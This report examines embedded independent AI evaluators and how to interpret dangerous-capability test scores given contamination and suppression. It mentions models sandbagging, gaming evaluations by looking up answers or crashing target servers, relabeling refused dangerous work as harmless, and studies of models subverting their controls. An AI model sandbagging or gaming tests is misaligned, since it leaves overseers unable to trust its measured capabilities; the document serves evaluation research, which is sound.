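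Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, which announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

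OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The programme that followed on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own assignment:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
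- **METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably to test its monitoring systems again.
- **Transluce** reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. It takes no payment, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

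In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that the assignments are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

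### Does the access include training data?

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which list "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors may receive. Apollo is to get "relevant training data", and METR gets records of the model's attempts at tasks during the reinforcement-learning run. Those records would be a very good place to look for benchmark questions, because they would include the model's attempts at any test it practised on. But all of this access is for questions about alignment and monitoring, and none of the four assignments includes checking benchmark scores for contamination.

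Anthropic said in its announcement that it can't share training information publicly for commercial reasons, and it offered evaluators deep access instead. METR's team could therefore probably examine training data if its work required it. But METR's published work so far concerns risk, and Anthropic hasn't announced an audit of benchmark contamination.

The first results show that an evaluator with inside access can publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most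 informative, leaving readers with the conclusions and a description of what was missing.

An evaluator with access to a developer's private data may find contamination easier to report on than most subjects. She can say that she searched all the post-training data for a certain benchmark and found 12 rephrased questions, or none, without revealing anything that would help a competitor. Readers would also need to know how good the search was. She could test it by adding rephrased questions to a copy of the data, then report how many the search found.

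Some of the terms would make it harder to expose a misleading developer. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't report that a headline score came from an internal model rather than the released one. It will, however, give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

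Inside access also has to begin during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo is concerned with dangerous behaviour, but the argument applies equally to a developer that tried 27 variants and deleted 26 before the evaluators arrived. An evaluator who is present during training can keep her own record of the data sets and variants, while one who comes for six weeks afterwards depends on the records the developer chose to keep.

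In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to pay for their work. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support these evaluators. A requirement to check the training data behind any score a company advertises would be a small addition to such a proposal, and it would raise the chance of detecting tricks that outsiders currently have almost no way to see.

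## Dangerous-capability tests and the standard of proof they need

Developers and governments also test whether a model could help someone attack computer systems, make a biological weapon or automate AI research. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. If tests suggest that a new model has reached a level, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. To release the model without added safeguards or restrictions, the developer needs a rule-out claim, which is a claim that the model lacks the ability.

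These tests affect how models are released. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks as a main reason. Ordinary benchmarks can matter too, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its safety framework, and SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of that ability until OpenAI found it contaminated.

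### When a low score pays

A developer gains from a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but it often gains from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, which saves the cost of safeguards and gets the model to customers sooner. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, by testing the model half-heartedly or counting every refusal as a failure.

If a model scores high on a dangerous-capability test, its developer can blame contamination. Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4.6 might have seen the 2025 AIME questions cast doubt on a result that made the model look good. The same warning about a bioweapons test would cast doubt on evidence of danger. The difficulty of proving that a model did *not* see a test usually counts against the developer, but here it would work in the developer's favour.

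Developers don't always want low scores, though. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's attacks in detail, and a company that sells security tools may well benefit from a reputation for having the most capable model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a developer's errors all lower the score.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning for AI companies. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the official test and reduced emissions during it. A developer could similarly train a model to fail the questions in a well-known test while leaving the underlying ability intact.

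### What a score supports

Contamination and suppression push a score in opposite directions. Let a be the share of comparable unseen tasks that the model could solve in skilled hands. The observed score is then

s = a + m − u,

where m is what memory adds, and u is what refusals, poor testing or deliberate training take away. Rearranging gives a = s − m + u. Memory normally doesn't lower a score, so m is at least zero, and therefore

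a ≤ s + u.

Suppose a model scores 12% on a public test whose questions it has probably seen. If nothing suppressed the score, its real ability is at most 12%, however much of that is memory. Contamination would raise the score, so a low score despite it is safer evidence that the model lacks the capability. But if refusals and poor testing could have lowered the score by 20 points, the real ability might be as high as 32%.

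| Score | The model may have seen the items | The model can't have seen the items |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Evidence against the ability, unless something suppressed the score | Evidence against the ability, and training on those particular items can't explain it |
| High | The model can produce these answers, but may be unable to solve new problems | Evidence for the ability |

Memorizing test items usually doesn't lower a model's scores, but there are exceptions. Hubble's contaminated models did worse on sentences that closely resembled a planted one, and on planted questions in a new format. Evaluators who rely on old items should therefore use them in their original form.

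SWE-bench Verified suffered from both contamination and faulty tests. Anyone using it to argue that a model was *not* dangerously good at programming should have worried more about the faulty tests, because those lowered the score.

The choice of test version can also hide an ability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a multiple-choice virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later ran a harder version in which a model has to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. (They published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.)

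### What fresh items can and can't detect

Developers have legitimate reasons to suppress dangerous knowledge. They can leave hazardous texts out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or try to remove what it has learned (unlearning). If this works broadly, a low score is correct. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the suppression may not last, because a determined user can sometimes recover supposedly unlearned knowledge.

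If training lowered the model's scores only on the known test questions, new questions will reveal it. The random split that can reveal retained questions works here too. Suppose a new model scores 20% on the published half of 200 questions and 45% on the secret half. That gap is twice the margin of error, and contamination would have made the score on the published half higher, not lower. The developer may have trained the model to fail or refuse the published questions.

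New questions don't help if the model refuses everything on the subject, if the evaluator gives it too little time or too few tools, or if it recognises tests in general and underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). Those problems call for better elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. One method is to give it several attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, includes results reported as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

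### When memory is the danger

Suppose a question asks why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and the model has read the solution in a published paper. Its correct answer is weak evidence that it could fix a procedure nobody has written about, so it would be right to discount the answer when judging whether the model can solve new problems. The answer should still count when judging whether the model can supply known hazardous information, because a novice who asks for help gets good advice whether the model remembered the solution or worked it out.

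A model that has memorized "B and D" as the answer to question 17 can't use that memory to help anybody in a laboratory. An evaluator can distinguish memorized answers from useful knowledge by rewording the question, removing the options, or asking about a related fact from the same source. A test for useful knowledge can use facts that are decades old, as long as the wording is new.

Anyone with a search engine may already be able to find a fact that the model learned from the web, which is a good reason to compare people who have the model with people who have only the web. The score should still include memorised answers, because a model can gather scattered facts and explain them to someone who wouldn't have known what to search for.

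### Cyber tests on recent flaws

Cybersecurity has a steady supply of new test items, because software makers regularly publish fixes for newly discovered flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could work out from a fix how to attack computers that hadn't installed it yet. The tests covered 21 flaws in Windows and 18 in the Firefox browser. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw, and Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models for the tests.

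Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the Windows flaws and turned 8 of them into attacks that took full control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15, but no model other than Mythos Preview took full control. On Firefox, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks and Opus 4.8 built 2.

The Windows flaws date from January and February 2026. Xiao and colleagues say this is after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may be true only of its "reliable" cutoff, since its training data may run to January 2026. Any overlap probably matters little, because the task gave the models the fix and the official description of each flaw, so remembering those would not help. Only remembering a published attack, or a detailed analysis of one, would have helped.

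Anthropic went further in a study of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in a simulator on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the resulting attacks were worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it would have made about $218 in profit.

Finding a previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of ability, as is solving an open problem. But a search for unknown flaws can't rule out a dangerous capability. If a model finds nothing in 2,849 contracts, there may have been nothing to find. Failures on the Windows flaws are much more informative because those flaws were all real. Hacking competitions for people, some of which Anthropic has entered with Claude, have the same advantage because the organisers know that each challenge has a solution.

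Evaluators also have to check how a model succeeded. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of tests run by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models found the answers online in at least 0.3% of runs. On an internal test, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the model crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Looking up a solution invalidates a claim about the model's own skill, but not necessarily one about what a person could do with the model, because a real attacker can search the web too.

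### Private questions in biology

Biology has no comparable stream of new questions, so evaluators depend on ones that specialists write and keep private. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. It outscored every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions.

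A private test isn't necessarily secret from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on versions of this one in spring 2025. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on the questions, and it would have had little reason to, since a higher score invites stricter safeguards. Even if it had, a model that has learned expert advice on laboratory problems can pass that advice on.

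SecureBio's specialists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. They gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study. This is only one example, but it is better evidence of how the model handles new problems than the test scores are.

In a test of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. It also sometimes refused and then solved the task anyway, labeling the solution a harmless alternative. Scoring refusals as failures would understate what a user could get from the model, but leaving them out may remove the most dangerous tasks. A low score on a test with many refusals can't rule out a dangerous capability until an evaluator has tried a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

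### A trial with 153 novices

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The most direct way to test for such an expansion is an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse.

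Contamination isn't a problem in this design. If a model has memorized a useful procedure, participants who ask for it benefit, and that benefit is part of what the trial measures. The internet group shows how much people could have found without the model.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models had been chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, so even a high score on unseen questions may not mean that a model helps novices much in a real laboratory.

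The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for almost every intermediate step, more of its members reached it. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are good evidence against a tenfold improvement from mid-2025 models, but they can't rule out a doubling and are little guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

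### What zero successes can prove

A developer may give its model 20 new dangerous tasks, see it fail all of them, and conclude that it lacks the ability. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is q, the chance that it fails n independent ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 tasks, that is 1 − 0.861, or about 14%. A model that solves one in eight such tasks on average would still fail all 20 about 7% of the time.

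| New tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A handy approximation for larger sets is 3/n. A single success among 60 tasks raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

Opus 4.8, for example, took full control of Windows in none of the 21 cases, which puts an upper bound of about 13% on its success rate. Xiao and colleagues report that it came close in several attempts, and it did build two working attacks on Firefox. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the Windows test alone that Opus 4.8 couldn't build attacks.

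The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The tasks are independent.** Repeated attempts at one task don't count as new tasks. In a further test with 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws every time. That made 900 attempts, but there were still only 18 flaws.
- **The model really tried.** GPT-5.4 refused 35% of one of SecureBio's private tests. If a model refuses 35% of 60 tasks and fails the other 39, the bound is 7.4%, and it applies only to tasks like the ones it attempted.
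- **The evaluator is as skilled as an attacker.** If she gets only half the successes that a skilled attacker would, the bound for 60 tasks doubles to about 10%.
- **The tasks resemble the real threat.** No number of failed chemistry questions can rule out an ability in virology.

The acceptable bound also depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker can easily make 20 attempts on software, but may not be able to if each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

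### What existing rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) has the most detailed requirements. Developers that sign its safety chapter must conduct rigorous evaluations with "internal validity", meaning results that are as accurate as possible within the test. The code suggests, but does not separately require, keeping test data out of training as one way to demonstrate this, for instance by respecting canary strings. These are unique markers that test makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them.

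Keeping test data out of training mainly prevents inflated scores. The Code has a separate requirement for suppressed scores: elicitation must minimise underperformance and sandbagging, and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. Evaluators must also get enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases, while SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for about a week.

The Code also requires outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without permission, which keeps private questions out of the next model's training data if developers comply.

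The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Contamination could make this comparison misleading. Suppose the older model scored 65%, of which 15 points came from memory. A new model that has never seen the questions could score 63% and meet the condition, although its real ability is 13 points higher. The Code does tell signatories to allow a safety margin for measurement errors, but comparing the two models on items that neither has seen would be safer.

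Government institutes offer general advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document advises them to consider the risk of contamination and suggests keeping questions or answers private. It does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators get no guidance on whether a model's exposure to the test should change their conclusions. It builds on draft US practices that CAISI opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

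STREAM is a voluntary standard for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include stating which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability, what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered these interpretations in advance. The summary checklist has no item on whether the model could have seen the test.

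| Source | Exposure to the test | Suppressed scores |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Suggests keeping test data out of training | Requires strong elicitation and measures against sandbagging |
| International Network | Consider the risk; keep questions or answers private | Recommends elicitation experiments |
| STREAM | No checklist item | Report the model version, safeguards and elicitation methods |

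Company promises are less specific. McCaslin and colleagues quote passages from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which mentions whether a model has already seen the test. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and the reasons for its release decision. Anthropic commits to publishing "key information" about its evaluations.

Model reports have fallen short of STREAM. Reed and colleagues checked three from spring 2025 that were relatively detailed for their time, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Without them, a developer can see a high score and then attribute it to contamination.

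### Proposals and their costs

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more privately written tests but said they take a lot of resources. In cybersecurity, the cost of running new tests seems manageable. Mythos Preview's eight Windows attacks cost $15,700 in API credits, which is very little for a frontier developer. But there may be too few new flaws for a precise result. Xiao and colleagues found 21 suitable flaws in two months. At that rate, finding 60 would take nearly six months, and by then the oldest could be in a new model's training data.

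Trials with people are far slower. The novices' trial had 39 sessions of four hours, which comes to almost 24,000 participant-hours if everyone attends. Running such a trial before every release would take months of preparation plus eight weeks in the laboratory. It makes more sense to run trials periodically and use them to learn which quicker tests predict how much a model actually helps people.

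Keeping a test private protects it but makes it harder for readers to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the report whether the questions tested simple recall or complex planning. They suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, which would give away very little. If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms them in the report.

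A further objection to new questions in biology is that inventing a dangerous problem and checking its solution can create new hazardous knowledge. This seems a good reason to use old questions wherever they can support the claim, and to take new ones from harmless research that uses the same skills.

People who can do this work are also scarce. Evaluators need the same specialists to write good virology questions, check answers and set a human baseline. If a developer can't find a qualified outside evaluator, the Code lets it proceed without one, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. Shared facilities could help. NIST, the US standards institute, is launching a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, but its first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

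### A standard matched to the claim

None of these rules makes the evidence required on exposure depend on the kind of claim a developer is making. The scale below is an original proposal based on the arguments above, and no institution has adopted it.

| Claim | Evidence about exposure | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can supply known hazardous information | None, but the questions need new wording | A comparison with web search |
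| The model is too weak to need full testing | None, because old public items are acceptable | Items no harder than the real threat, strong elicitation, few refusals |
| The model lacks the ability, so it can go out without extra safeguards | Items that are newer than the frozen model or secret until the test | Outside evaluators, a version that doesn't refuse, a bound fixed in advance |
| The model can solve new dangerous problems | The same, for a firm conclusion | A check on how it succeeded |
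| A high score came only from contamination | The same, with new items as difficult as the old ones | A low score on the new items |

The third claim deserves the strictest test because an error could put a dangerous model into general use. Where an attacker gets only a few attempts, a reasonable minimum would be 60 independent tasks with no successes by the model. Software attacks need a much tighter upper limit on the model's success rate. If biologists can't produce 60 good tasks, the developer should report the limit that the available tasks support and keep some safeguards in place.

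The developer should bear the burden of proof for the last claim. Suppose a model solves 70% of an old test, and the developer says the model's real success rate is below 10%. To support that at the 95% confidence level, the developer would need to test the model on 29 new tasks of similar difficulty and see it fail every one. Until then, the developer should treat the high score as real.

This policy will sometimes delay a harmless model, but that can be worthwhile. For example, a month's delay might cost $30 million, while releasing the model without safeguards would cause $600 million of expected harm if the ability is real. Delay would then be worthwhile whenever the chance that the ability is real exceeds 5%. Nobody can estimate the harm precisely, but a suspicion of contamination rarely reduces the chance that the ability is real to almost nothing.

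A rule-out claim should also have an expiry date, because users keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models as rapidly overtaking expert baselines, so a comfortable margin may not last long. STREAM asks developers to predict how better elicitation could improve a model's performance over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights. A developer can add safeguards to a model behind an API if new tests show it is more dangerous than earlier ones did, but it can't recall weights already downloaded.
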